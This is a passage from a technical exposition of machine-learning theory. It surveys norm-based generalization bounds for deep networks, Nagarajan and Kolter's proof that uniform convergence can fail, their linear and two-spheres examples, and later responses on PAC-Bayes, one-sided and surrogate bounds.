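( B L √h / (γ√m) ) · ‖W_1‖ ‖W_2‖ ··· ‖W_L‖ · D

where h is the width, the number of units in a layer. In the version based on Neyshabur and colleagues' theorem,

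D = √( Σ ‖W_i − Z_i‖_F² / ‖W_i‖² )

- B, γ and √m play the same parts as in the linear case.
- The product of spectral norms takes the place of the length of w. It grows exponentially with depth unless the norms stay close to 1. At a norm of 2 per layer, it is 32 for five layers and about 10^15 for fifty.
- D is the distance from initialization. It measures how far training moved each layer from its random starting values Z_i, relative to the layer's spectral norm. The starting values contain no information about the data, so a bound needs to count only the movement away from them.
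- L√h is an explicit penalty for depth and width.

The original theorem by Neyshabur and colleagues measures the weights from zero instead of from Z_i. Bartlett and colleagues allow any reference matrices chosen before seeing the data, such as the identity for residual networks, whose layers each add a correction to their input. They also define D differently, as the sum of the distances that the individual units' incoming weights have moved, and their formula does not contain L√h. Width still matters indirectly, because this sum grows when many units move.

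The proof by Neyshabur and colleagues shows why the margin and the spectral norms belong together. It adds random noise to the trained weights and asks how much noise the network can tolerate before any score changes by more than γ/4. If the noise changes layer i by a matrix U_i that is small compared with W_i, the output changes by at most

2.72 · B · ‖W_1‖ ··· ‖W_L‖ · Σ ‖U_i‖ / ‖W_i‖

A network with a large margin and small spectral norms can therefore tolerate more noise in its weights. A PAC-Bayes theorem turns this tolerance into a bound. Adding more noise makes the distribution over weights diverge less from the prior, a distribution chosen before seeing the training data, and this makes the bound smaller.

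For a network with five layers of width 1,024, inputs of length 1, 60,000 examples, a margin of 10 and D = 5, the simplified formula gives 0.33 if each layer's spectral norm is 1 and about 10 if it is 2. The constants and logarithms in Neyshabur and colleagues' proof multiply these values by roughly 370, so even the smaller one becomes more than 100.

Neyshabur and colleagues also showed when their bound is tighter than a VC-dimension bound, which is of order Lh/√m. Even in the most favourable case, where B times the product of spectral norms is no larger than the margin, each layer's Frobenius norm must be well below √(h/L) times its spectral norm. The Frobenius norm can never exceed √h times the spectral norm, so their bound is tighter only when each matrix acts strongly in a few directions and weakly in the rest. They describe Dziugaite and Roy's numerically computed bounds as much tighter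 than their own.

Both 2017 results still improved on older bounds that multiply Frobenius norms across layers. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) illustrates how fast that product grows. If each of the L layers has a weight matrix with a spectral norm of 1 that stretches r directions equally, the older bounds require on the order of r^L examples. For r = 100 and five layers, that is on the order of 10 billion examples.

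### Distinguishing real labels from random ones

Bartlett and colleagues tested their measure on a version of AlexNet, trained without regularization on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The product of spectral norms was larger for random labels and closely followed the gap between test and training error. It kept growing after the gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this growth.

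They then compared the distribution of margins across the training set. The raw margins looked similar for true and random labels. When they divided the margins by the spectral complexity (the product of spectral norms times D), those for random labels were clearly smaller. The normalized margins also reflected how hard each dataset is. They were much larger for MNIST than for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, which has similar images in 100 classes, they were about as small as for CIFAR-10 with random labels, in line with its high test error. Weight decay made no visible difference.

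This is progress on the problem Zhang and colleagues posed, but the experiment compares easy and hard data for only one architecture and one training recipe. It doesn't show that the measure responds correctly when the amount of data or the training method changes.

### Bounds that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks with five layers of width 1,024 on different amounts of MNIST data, updating the weights after every example (a batch size of 1). They stopped training each network once it classified 99 percent of its training examples correctly by a margin of at least 10. This rule makes the networks comparable across dataset sizes and keeps ê_γ at or below 0.01 when γ is 10.

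The test error fell in proportion to m^−0.43, while both 2017 bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With ten times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of 2.7 and the bounds rose by a factor of at least 4.8. A VC bound is large, but it shrinks as 1/√m.

The growth comes from the weights. The product of spectral norms increased roughly in proportion to m, which more than cancels the √m in the denominator. The distance from initialization grew at least as fast as m^0.4, but it adds less than that to the bounds because the formula divides each layer's distance by its spectral norm. The first layer changed the most.

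To improve the bounds, Nagarajan and Kolter considered measuring distance from the centre of the region that training reaches from a given starting point, instead of from the starting point itself. This doesn't help, because networks trained from the same starting point also ended further apart as m grew, whether they were trained on different samples or on the same sample in a different order. Setting γ to the median margin slowed the bounds' growth to m^0.48, but half the training examples then count as errors, so the bound on the true error is at least 0.5 before any other term is added. Changing the width didn't help either, with the bounds growing as m^0.94 at width 128 and m^0.79 at width 2,000.

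Larger batches and shallower networks gave better results, though the bounds still shrank more slowly than the error.

| Setting | Bounds change as | Test error changes as |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers, batch size 1 | m^0.68 | m^−0.43 |
| Batch size 32 | m^−0.23 | m^−0.44 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | m^−0.066 | m^−0.35 |

Nagarajan and Kolter attribute the effect of batch size to noisy updates based on single examples, which move the weights in ways that matter little for the network's answers. With m fixed at 16,384, the smallest batches gave slightly lower test error than the largest but bounds about 100 times as high. The distance from initialization and the spectral norms grew at least as fast as m^0.3 even with a squared loss, which, unlike cross-entropy, can't always be lowered further by increasing the weights.

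These measurements come from small networks and an easy dataset, and the batch-size result shows that the growth isn't universal. Still, they rule out the weight norms as a general explanation for why more data helps. Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that uniform convergence itself was the problem, and they prove in the same paper that it can fail in certain settings.

### Five criteria for an explanation

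Their paper sets out what a bound would have to do to explain generalization in deep learning:

1. It is small, ideally below 1.
2. It depends on width and depth in the same way as the generalization error, which often falls as networks get wider.
3. It applies to the network that stochastic gradient descent returns, without modification or added regularization.
4. It increases with the share of randomly flipped training labels.
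5. It decreases with the size of the training set at the same rate as the generalization error.

Researchers had already been working towards the first four criteria, though no bound known in 2019 met all four. Nagarajan and Kolter added the fifth. The 2017 bounds meet the third, and Bartlett and colleagues' experiments are evidence that they meet the fourth. They fail the first and second, and they failed the fifth in every setting in the table. The non-vacuous bounds of the time met the first but applied to networks that their designers had compressed, randomized or optimized further. A certificate needs to meet only the first criterion and, if the original network is in use, the third.

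### Do the measures track generalization?

Even a vacuous bound might correctly rank networks by their generalization gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 measures this way on over 10,000 convolutional networks in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. Their main analysis used 2,187 training configurations on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three values of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width. They aimed to train all the networks to the same low training loss, then compared each measure's ranking of the networks with the ranking by generalization gap.

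The score is Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if a measure orders every pair of networks correctly, 0 if it does no better than chance and −1 if it orders every pair incorrectly. The second column of results averages the score over comparisons in which only one setting changes.

| Measure | All pairs | One setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
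| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Inverse of the margin | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Frobenius norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Distance from initialization | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |

The spectral bound, similar to Bartlett and colleagues', was the worst in the table. It ordered about 77 percent of pairs wrongly, and its correlation was negative for each of the seven settings. Much of this is because deeper networks generalized better in these experiments, while the bound's product over layers usually grows with depth. More dropout also usually reduced the gap while increasing the norms. Measuring the weights from zero instead of from initialization improved the spectral bound's score, but it stayed negative.

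Sharpness, which measures how easily a small change to the weights in the worst possible direction raises the training error, did best. The path norm, which multiplies the weights along each route from input to output and combines the results, came next. Its overall score needs some caution, because Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure that depended only on depth and was otherwise random would score 0.362. But that measure would score only 0.11 when one setting changes at a time, so the path norm does capture something besides depth.

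These results don't contradict the 2017 experiments, because Bartlett and colleagues changed only the labels, while Jiang and colleagues changed only the training procedure. The spectral norms respond to both changes, but when the training procedure changes, they grow as the generalization gap shrinks, which is the opposite of what the bounds would predict.

Later evaluations have been more critical. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) criticizes Jiang and colleagues' use of averages, which can hide complete failures. It examined 24 related measures in 1.6 million comparisons on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Every measure had at least one experimental setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. On SVHN alone, some measures were fairly reliable in 90 percent of settings.

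Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, measured the path norm of ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures. With ordinary gradient descent with momentum, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as they added data. With Adam, another common optimizer, at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and rose and fell irregularly. With Adam at a tenth of that learning rate, it started above 100,000 and fell by a factor of about 10,000 as the data increased. The test error hardly differed between the three versions. The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted all its training data.

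In the same paper, Zhang and Louis also study networks that compute the same function when all their weights grow by a common factor. They prove that two training schedules for such a network can produce identical predictions at every step while the weights under one become vastly larger. A measure based on weight size then gives very different values for the same predictor. This problem is separate from the limits on tightness that Gastpar and colleagues proved.

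### Results from 2026

Most norm-based bounds for deep networks still depend on a product of weight norms, according to *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2026). *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes norm-based bounds as generally vacuous and adds that some cannot be computed because they contain unknown constants or require a limit on the size of the inputs.

Theorists have refined the other factors. In *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) change the noise used in Neyshabur and colleagues' proof. The original proof adds equal noise to every weight, although a network may tolerate much more noise in some weights than in others. Yi and colleagues fit the noise to these differences and to the architecture, and obtain bounds comparable to or tighter than earlier ones for fully connected,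 convolutional and residual networks. A tighter bound can still be far above 1. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) extends the approach to transformers, the architecture behind language models.

The best numerical results are for shallow networks. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer and combine the path norm with the distance from initialization. For a network with one output, their measure is

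κ = Σ_j |v_j| · ‖w_j − w_j⁰‖

where w_j⁰ and w_j are the incoming weights of hidden unit j before and after training, and v_j is the weight from that unit to the output. A unit that moved far adds little if the output hardly depends on it. Earlier bounds multiply the total movement by the total size of the output weights, which can be larger by a factor of √h. This happens, for example, if only one of h equally weighted units moves. The full bound has a further term for the units' responses at initialization, and it depends on the width explicitly only through logarithms.

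Lei and Xie computed the bound, including all its constants, for telling the digit 1 from 7 on 13,007 MNIST images and aeroplanes from cars on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The widest network had 262,144 hidden units and about 268 million weights, more than 20,000 per training example. The bound stayed below 1 at every width on both tasks, and none of the earlier bounds in the comparison did. Norm-based bounds can therefore be non-vacuous, meaning below 1, for heavily overparameterized networks.

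The result has limits. The tasks have two classes, so a bound below 1 can still be no better than guessing. Training stopped when the training error fell below 10 percent, or after 20 passes through the data for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10. Stopping this early keeps the weights closer to their starting values than training to a perfect fit would. All the networks used the same optimizer and initial learning rate, although Zhang and Louis found the ordinary path norm very sensitive to both. The experiments varied the width but not the sample size, so they do not show whether this bound shrinks as fast as the error when the data increase.

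## Can uniform convergence fail even for only the networks that training produces?

Norm-based bounds shrink the hypothesis class by leaving out functions with large weights. These bounds may grow with the sample size only because weight size is a poor guide to which functions to leave out. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore considered the case most favorable to uniform convergence, in which the class contains only functions that training can return. They proved that in some settings the resulting bound is still close to 1, even though every function in the class has a true error close to 0.

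### The smallest class that gives a valid bound

Hoeffding's inequality gives a very small bound for a class containing a single function. But training on a different sample returns a different function, which that bound wouldn't cover. A blog post from Locus Lab, Kolter's research group, explains that a valid bound has to cover the functions that training returns on almost all samples. It can leave out the rest because a bound may fail with probability δ.

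Nagarajan and Kolter turn this into a definition. Hold fixed everything random about training except the sample, such as the initial weights, so that each sample leads to exactly one function. Then:

1. Choose a collection C of possible training samples of size m, with a total probability of at least 1 − δ.
2. Keep only the functions that training returns on samples in C. Call this class H_C.
3. Find the largest value of |e(h) − ê_S(h)| for any function h in H_C and any sample S in C, where ê_S(h) is the error of h on S.

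The tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound, written ε_unif-alg, is the smallest value that any choice of C can give.

Step 3 compares every function with every sample in C, including samples the function was not trained on. If it compared each function only with its own training sample, the result would describe the generalization error directly and would no longer be uniform convergence.

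Nobody could compute ε_unif-alg for a real task, because choosing C well requires complete knowledge of the data distribution. It is still useful, because bounds based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity can never be smaller than it is. If ε_unif-alg is close to 1, no refinement of those methods will give a useful bound.

### A learner with hidden mistakes

A toy example in the paper's appendix illustrates the main idea. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* uses the same example as a warm-up. The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and a fixed rule gives the correct labels. The learner returns a function that follows this rule except at −x for every training input x, where it gives the wrong label.

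The learner's true error is zero, because a new input has zero probability of landing exactly on one of m isolated points. Its training error is also zero. Negating every input in a training sample S and giving each its correct label produces a second sample, S′. The function trained on S gets every example in S′ wrong, so its error on S′ differs from its true error by 1, the largest difference possible.

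The only way to avoid this would be to leave S′ out of C. Samples come in mirrored pairs, S and S′, and the function trained on either one misclassifies every point in the other, so C could contain at most one sample from each pair. Since a Gaussian centred on zero gives S and S′ the same probability, such a C would have probability at most one half, but 95 percent confidence requires at least 0.95. Any valid C therefore contains both members of some pair, and ε_unif-alg is 1 even though the learner never makes a mistake in practice.

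This learner is contrived because it starts with the correct rule and then adds errors to it. Nagarajan and Kolter's main theorem instead concerns a linear classifier trained by gradient descent.

### The theorem and the linear example

Each input has two parts. The signal, x₁, has a small number of coordinates, K, and equals 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1 with equal probability) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise, x₂, has D coordinates, drawn independently of each other and of the label from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 32/D.

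The classifier computes a score, w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂, and answers with its sign. Its weights start at zero and take one gradient step of size 1 to raise y times the score on each training example. The trained weights are then

w₁ = 2mu and w₂ = Σ yᵢ x₂ᵢ

The signal weights point in exactly the right direction. The noise weights are the sum of the training sample's noise vectors, each multiplied by the sign of its label.

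Theorem 3.1 holds for any positive ε and any δ below 1/4, provided that D is large enough, of order m ln(m/δ) and m ln(1/ε). The generalization error is then at most ε, while

ε_unif-alg ≥ 1 − ε

To see why, multiply the score by the correct label, so that a positive result means a right answer. The signal contributes 2m · 2 · ‖u‖² = 4 on every example. The noise contributes different amounts on different kinds of example:

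- On a new example, x₂ is independent of all m noise vectors in w₂. The product of two independent noise vectors has mean 0 and standard deviation 32/√D, so the sum of m such products has a standard deviation of 32√(m/D).
- On a training example, w₂ contains that example's own noise vector. Its product with itself is its squared length, which is close to 32. The other vectors add a random amount as before.
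- On a training example with its noise reversed, so that x₂ becomes −x₂, the same product is close to −32.

With 1,000 examples and a million noise coordinates, the random amount has a standard deviation of about 1.

| Example | Signal | Own noise vector | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| New example | 4 | none | 4 |
| Training example with noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

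The classifier gets a new example wrong only if the random amount falls more than 4 below its mean, which happens about 4 times in 100,000. It would get a reversed example right only if the random amount reached about 28, which is nearly 28 standard deviations, so in practice it gets all 1,000 wrong.

These figures come from direct calculation with Gaussian variables. The proof uses looser inequalities, which require at least 13.5 million noise coordinates at this sample size and 95 percent confidence. The difference affects only how large D has to be.

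An ordinary norm-based bound also fails here. The trained weights have length about 6√m, the inputs have length about 5.7, and the training margins are about 36, so the margin term in the bound for linear classifiers, 2ΛB/(γ√m), is about 2 at every sample size. The theorem also rules out getting a better two-sided uniform-convergence bound from some other property of the noise weights, because it covers every way of choosing C.

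### Why the bad samples stay in

Let S′ be the sample S with every noise vector negated and the signals and labels unchanged. A Gaussian variable with mean 0 is as likely to take the value −z as z, so S′ has the same distribution as S. On its own, S′ is indistinguishable from an ordinary training sample, and it is bad only for the function trained on S.

Nagarajan and Kolter's proof takes any collection C with probability at least 1 − δ and draws a random sample S. Four things can go wrong:

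- S lies outside C, with probability at most δ.
- S′ lies outside C, also with probability at most δ, because S′ has the same distribution as S.
- The function trained on S has a true error above ε, with probability at most δ.
- That function gets some example in S′ right, with probability at most 2δ/3.

By the union bound, the chance that at least one of them happens is less than 4δ. If δ is below 1/4, this chance is below 1, so there is a sample S for which none of them happens. Both the function trained on S and S′ remain after the pruning. The function has a true error of at most ε but an error of 1 on S′, so the two errors differ by at least 1 − ε.

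By Hoeffding's inequality, samples like S′ are extremely improbable for any one function. But each function has different bad samples, and C has to be the same for all functions. A theorist can therefore remove samples with a total probability of only δ across all the functions together.

At 95 percent confidence, none of the four things goes wrong for at least 80 percent of training samples, so the problem is common. This matters because many bounds, including those based on weight norms, give a different limit for each trained function. The tightest such limit for a given function is the largest difference between its true error and its error on any sample in C. For at least 80 percent of training samples, the trained function's limit is also 1 − ε or more.

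Changing the loss doesn't help either. Many proofs use the ramp loss, which also penalizes correct predictions with a margin below γ. A larger γ can make the uniform convergence term smaller, but it raises the training loss. Nagarajan and Kolter show that for every γ, the sum of this term and the training loss is at least one half on more than a fraction δ of training sets. Uniform convergence with this loss therefore can't guarantee, with confidence 1 − δ, an error below that of a coin flip.

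### What makes the pruned class so rich

The class left after pruning can still fit random labels, even though all its members share the same signal weights and nearly all of them have a tiny true error.

We can assign any labels s₁, …, s_m to the noise vectors of a typical sample. A training set could contain the same noise vectors with these labels and the matching signals, and training on it would return the noise weights Σ sᵢ x₂ᵢ. On the original examples, the resulting classifier's scores are close to 4yᵢ + 32sᵢ. The noise term determines the sign, so the classifier reproduces the chosen labels. The set of all functions that training can return therefore shatters the sample, just as the full class of a large network does. Removing a δ share of samples is not enough to change this.

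Nagarajan and Kolter also sketch a no-free-lunch argument that no learner can match the best function in the pruned class on every distribution. They describe a distribution that puts half its probability on m examples with wrong labels. Some function in the class fits it almost perfectly, but a learner trained on only some of the wrong labels can't predict the rest, so its error stays above about 1/16. The linear classifier has to do well only on the simple distribution that generated its data, not on distributions like this one.

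### How much the linear example proves

The failure depends on the two-sided definition. The classifier's error on S′ is far higher than its true error. A one-sided bound would be unaffected by this difference, and Locus Lab's post confirms that one-sided uniform convergence works in these examples. However, nearly all existing tools are two-sided.

Another limitation is that the data distribution changes with the sample size, because u has length 1/√m. If u kept its length from 1,000 examples as the sample grew, the signal's contribution to the score would grow in proportion to m. At 8,000 examples it would be 32, enough to cancel the reversed noise, and the classifier would get about half of the reversed examples right. So the theorem shows that uniform convergence fails on a different task for each sample size, not that it fails on one task at every sample size.

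The example's generalization error behaves roughly like exp(−D/m), so with D fixed it rises as m grows, whereas real networks improve with more data. This flaw is easier to repair. Nagarajan and Kolter attribute it to the classifier learning the signal direction exactly. Having to estimate that direction from the examples would add an error of order √(K/m). With enough noise coordinates, this added error would dominate, and the total error would fall as m grew.

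Setting the classifier's noise weights to zero leaves only K weights, so an ordinary bound for the modified classifier is small when K is much smaller than m. But no two-sided uniform convergence argument can extend that bound to the original classifier. This is a problem for the common strategy of proving a good bound for a simplified network and then extending it to the network that training produced.

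### PAC-Bayes bounds

An appendix to the paper argues that the theorem also applies to PAC-Bayes bounds for ordinary, non-random classifiers. PAC-Bayes bounds seem to escape the theorem because theorists usually write them as limits on how far the true error can exceed the training error.

A PAC-Bayes bound starts with a prior P over the weights. After training, the user chooses a second distribution Q, often the trained weights plus random noise. Let ê(Q) and e(Q) be the average training error and true error of models drawn from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q,

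kl( ê(Q) ‖ e(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2m/δ) ) / (m − 1)

KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q departs from the prior. On the left, kl compares two error rates:

kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln( (1 − a)/(1 − b) )

This quantity is large whenever the two rates are far apart, whichever is higher. For rates of 1 percent and 99 percent, it is about 4.5 in either order. In the familiar, simplified one-sided form, e(Q) − ê(Q) is at most √(2p) + 2p, where p is the right-hand side of the original inequality.

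In the linear example, suppose that Q adds so little noise to the trained weights that the random classifiers behave like the original. Their average error is then near 1 on S′, while their average true error is near 0, so p must be large for the inequality to hold on S′. Because p depends only on P, Q, m and δ, it has the same value on the real training sample S, and the bound computed from S is therefore also large.

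Adding more noise can make p smaller, but then the random classifiers no longer behave like the original one. To say anything about the original, a proof has to account for the change. Nagarajan and Kolter examine two standard ways of doing this, for δ below 1/12:

- One method adds terms for how much the noise changes the true error and the training error. In the linear example, the resulting bound is at least about 0.22.
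- The other method, which Neyshabur and colleagues used for their spectral bound, chooses noise too weak to overturn any answer with a sufficient margin. The resulting bound is at least about 1 − 3.5ε, which is close to 1.

The result for the first method is weaker than the paper's description of these guarantees as nearly vacuous. The proof shows that the method's bound can't come close to the true error, which is almost zero, but it doesn't show that the bound must be vacuous. On a balanced two-class task with zero training error, a bound of 0.22 would be well below the 0.5 error of a coin flip.

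The argument also doesn't cover bounds on the random classifiers themselves. Dziugaite and Roy's non-vacuous bound, which applies to a network with random weights, doesn't contradict the argument, according to Locus Lab's post. Locus Lab suggests that noise makes a network depend less on its training data, which would make a good bound easier to prove. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect, but don't prove, that no method can turn PAC-Bayes bounds into purely one-sided bounds for ordinary classifiers.

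### From linear classifiers to networks

The linear example needs far more noise coordinates than training examples. The paper gives a second proof, for a network with infinitely many hidden units, in which the number of coordinates has to grow only like the logarithm of m. The hidden units use exponential functions instead of ReLU, their weights stay at their random starting values, and training changes only the output weights. After one gradient step per example, the network's score on an input z is

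h(z) = Σ yᵢ exp( ‖(z + xᵢ)/2‖² )

Each training example moves the score towards its own label, with a far larger effect on inputs that resemble it. Each input has D signal coordinates, equal to yu for label y and a vector u of length √D/2, and D noise coordinates with variance 1. For a typical new input, the exponent is about 0.75D for each training example of the same class and 0.5D for each example of the other class. The network therefore classifies the input correctly if D is large compared with ln m.

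Reversing the signal and label of every training example while keeping its noise produces the bad sample, which again has the same distribution as the original. Each altered example shares its noise with the training example it came from. This gives that training example an exponent of about D, but its label is the opposite of the altered example's. The training examples with the correct label reach only about 0.75D, so the network misclassifies every altered example.

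This network is in effect a linear classifier with infinitely many random features, because its hidden weights are frozen. Nagarajan and Kolter had no formula for the trained weights of an ordinary ReLU network with trainable hidden units, so they tested that case experimentally.

### The two spheres

The task is to tell apart points from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, both centred on the origin. One class is distributed uniformly on the sphere of radius 1 and the other on the sphere of radius 1.1. Unlike in the linear example, no coordinates are reserved for noise, and the training set has more points than there are coordinates.

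Nagarajan and Kolter trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units and about 100 million weights on 4,096 to 65,536 examples. They used stochastic gradient descent with batches of 64 and the same stopping rule as in their MNIST experiments.

The bad sample S′ comes from moving each training point straight outwards or inwards to the other sphere and giving it that sphere's label. Because both classes are spread evenly in all directions, S′ has the same distribution as S. Its labels are also correct, so a network that had learned the exact rule would make no errors on S′.

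The test error fell roughly as m^−0.5, so 16 times as much data cut it to about a quarter. But the network misclassified every point in S′, even with more than 60,000 training examples. Nothing in the training procedure encouraged these mistakes. If the same happens for nearly all training samples, the argument from the linear example applies, and ε_unif-alg is close to 1.

Two-dimensional slices through the input space show that the network's decision boundary bends around training points. Near a training point on the inner sphere, the boundary bulges out past the outer sphere. Near a training point on the outer sphere, it dips inside the inner sphere. In both cases, the network mislabels the nearest point of the opposite class, which is only 0.1 away. Around new points, the boundary usually runs between the spheres. In 1,000 dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are typically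 about 1.4 apart, which is probably why new points rarely fall into a bulge.

Locus Lab's post repeats the experiment on a smaller scale, with 500 dimensions, 10,000 hidden units, radii of 1 and 1.2, and 1,024 to 8,192 examples. The error on S′ again stayed at or near 100 percent while the test error fell. The post also responds to a suggestion that norm-based bounds grow with the sample because larger samples contain more unusual, hard-to-fit examples. The spheres contain no unusual examples because every direction on them is equivalent.

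The effect depends on the settings. When the outer sphere had a radius of 2, the network classified both new points and S′ perfectly, so this argument no longer showed that uniform convergence fails. According to Locus Lab's post, stopping training early can also make the errors on S′ disappear. Adding enough data can too, unless the network is made larger, the spheres are moved closer together or training continues for longer.

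Nagarajan and Kolter reply that ε_unif-alg assumes complete knowledge of the data distribution, whereas a practical bound typically assumes little more than a maximum length for the inputs and so has to hold for many distributions at once. Even when the spheres are far apart, the boundary may have small bulges that don't reach the other sphere. The trained network would fail on the projected points for some other pair of spheres lying within those bulges, and a bound that also had to cover that pair would be vacuous. This argument, which they describe as very informal, is plausible, but it concerns a weaker kind of bound than the theorem does, and they didn't measure any such bulges.

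For the ReLU network, a proof shows that a bad sample makes the bound vacuous, but only experiments show that the network fails on that sample. *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) later gave a full proof for a two-layer network that learns a quadratic problem. The paper presents this as the first proof that a neural network generalizes where uniform convergence fails, outside the regime in which a very wide network behaves like a linear model with fixed features.

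### A simple boundary with small fluctuations

From these examples, Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that gradient descent gives large networks a decision boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many small fluctuations around the training points. The large-scale shape would determine the error on new data, because new inputs almost never fall where the fluctuations are. But the positions of the fluctuations depend on the training sample, and a class that contains all their possible arrangements is too rich for uniform convergence to give a useful bound.

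They make this more concrete with the linear model that very wide networks approach under some conditions. Its score is w·φ(x), where φ(x) is a long list of random features of the input. They conjecture that the trained weights split into two parts, w₁ + w₂, as in the linear example. The first part determines the answer on most inputs and may have a small uniform convergence bound on its own. The second encodes accidental patterns in the training sample and has almost no effect on new inputs. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin later conjectured a similar split.

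Nagarajan and Kolter tested a simpler explanation for why margin bounds perform poorly before they blamed uniform convergence. A network might have a simple decision boundary but unusually high scores close to its training points. Its margins would then be much larger on training data than on new data, and a bound that also limits this difference would have to be large. On MNIST, however, the average difference fell as m^−0.33, where m is the number of training examples, and with large samples it was far below the margin of 10 required in training. Inflated scores therefore explain at most part of the problem.

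The conjecture is harder to test on photographs or text than on spheres. The argument requires changing the training sample in a way that preserves its distribution but makes the network's answers wrong. The symmetry of the spheres provides such a change, but the distribution of natural images is unknown, so it is hard to confirm that a change preserves it.

Nagarajan and Kolter suggest studying the existing non-vacuous bounds for compressed or randomized networks instead. Compression and added noise may work by suppressing w₂. If so, one might prove a small bound for the remaining part and then show separately that w₂ rarely changes a prediction.

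*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) also separates what a network learns from harmless noise. Training hardly changes some combinations of the network's outputs on its training examples, and the paper calls these directions the reservoir. Litman and Guo prove that errors left in the reservoir do not affect the network's predictions on any test set.

This resembles the conjecture, but the harmless noise is of a different kind. Litman and Guo's result covers every possible test set, including samples like S′, on which the small fluctuations cause errors. Those fluctuations must therefore come from directions that training did fit. For noise in these directions, Litman and Guo prove the weaker result that, under a stability assumption, its effect on test predictions builds up more slowly than that of genuine patterns.

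## Can uniform convergence be applied in a way that works?

The 2019 theorem covers two-sided bounds for models trained on particular data distributions without explicit regularization. Researchers have since found several ways to use uniform convergence outside these limits, but so far these methods work mainly for linear or nearly linear models whose data distribution is known.

### One-sided bounds and regularization

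A one-sided bound avoids the theorem because the trained function's error on a bad sample is higher than its true error. However, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, point out that a small one-sided bound exists for any algorithm that generalizes well. The class can consist of all functions that training can return and whose true error is at most ε. An error rate can't be negative, so e(h) − ê(h) is at most ε for every function in this class, on any sample. But choosing the class this way requires knowing that trained functions have low true error, which is what the bound was supposed to prove. An informative one-sided bound needs a class that can be defined without this knowledge, such as all functions with small weights.

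When Nagarajan and Kolter submitted their paper to NeurIPS, one reviewer called the construction "a bit of a 'straw man'" because it used no regularization, which is meant to limit the size of the weights. Other algorithms might generalize just as well and also have good uniform convergence bounds. Nagarajan and Kolter replied that many earlier studies had examined unregularized training and that such networks often generalize. The reviewer raised the paper's score but still wanted to know what happens with a very small amount of regularization. The published paper includes a disclaimer that uniform convergence may still work when gradient descent uses explicit regularization, such as weight decay.

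The reply is good if the aim is to explain generalization, since an explanation must also cover unregularized networks that generalize. It is weaker if the aim is to certify that a network generalizes, because a developer who needs a certificate can choose a training method that makes one easier to obtain.

Ordinary weight decay would not be enough in the linear example, though. Suppose that training maximizes the sum of y times the score over the training examples, minus a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖². The best weights are then

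w = (1/λ) Σ yᵢxᵢ

These are the original weights divided by λ. Dividing all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any predictions, so the classifier still misclassifies every noise-reversed example. A useful penalty would have to shrink the noise weights more than the signal weights.

Another reviewer doubted that the examples resemble real networks, because the examples' scores are much higher on training data than on new data. The linear example does have this gap, but the networks Nagarajan and Kolter trained on MNIST showed it only to a limited extent. The theorem proves that uniform convergence can fail, but it doesn't establish how often this happens for the networks people use.

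### Bounding a surrogate

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replace the trained function h with a surrogate q, a related function for which uniform convergence does work. They then split the generalization error of h into three terms:

e(h) − ê(h) = [e(h) − e(q)] + [e(q) − ê(q)] + [ê(q) − ê(h)]

The first term is the difference in true error between the trained function and the surrogate. The second is the surrogate's generalization error, which a uniform convergence bound over all possible surrogates can limit. The third is the surrogate's extra training error. The equation holds for any q, so the difficulty is finding a surrogate for which all three terms are small or easy to calculate.

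In the linear example, the obvious surrogate is the same classifier with its noise weights set to zero. It makes no errors on training data or new data, so the second and third terms are zero. The first term is the original classifier's true error, which is tiny. But proving that it is tiny still requires the direct calculation with Gaussian noise, so the surrogate doesn't make the problem easier.

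Negrea and colleagues warn that two extreme choices of the surrogate q make the decomposition uninformative. If q is h itself, the second term is the whole generalization error. If q is an average over everything training could return on any sample, it doesn't depend on the data, and on average the third term is the whole generalization error. A useful surrogate has to keep some of the information in the training sample and discard the rest.

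They demonstrate this with a variant of the toy learner. The inputs are strings of random bits, the label records whether at least half of the bits are 0, and a string's mirror image has every bit flipped. The learner mislabels the mirror image of each training input, unless that image is also a training input. With 100 bits and 1,000 examples, the learner's true error is at most 1,000/2^100, which is practically zero, but the mirrored training sample is again a bad sample.

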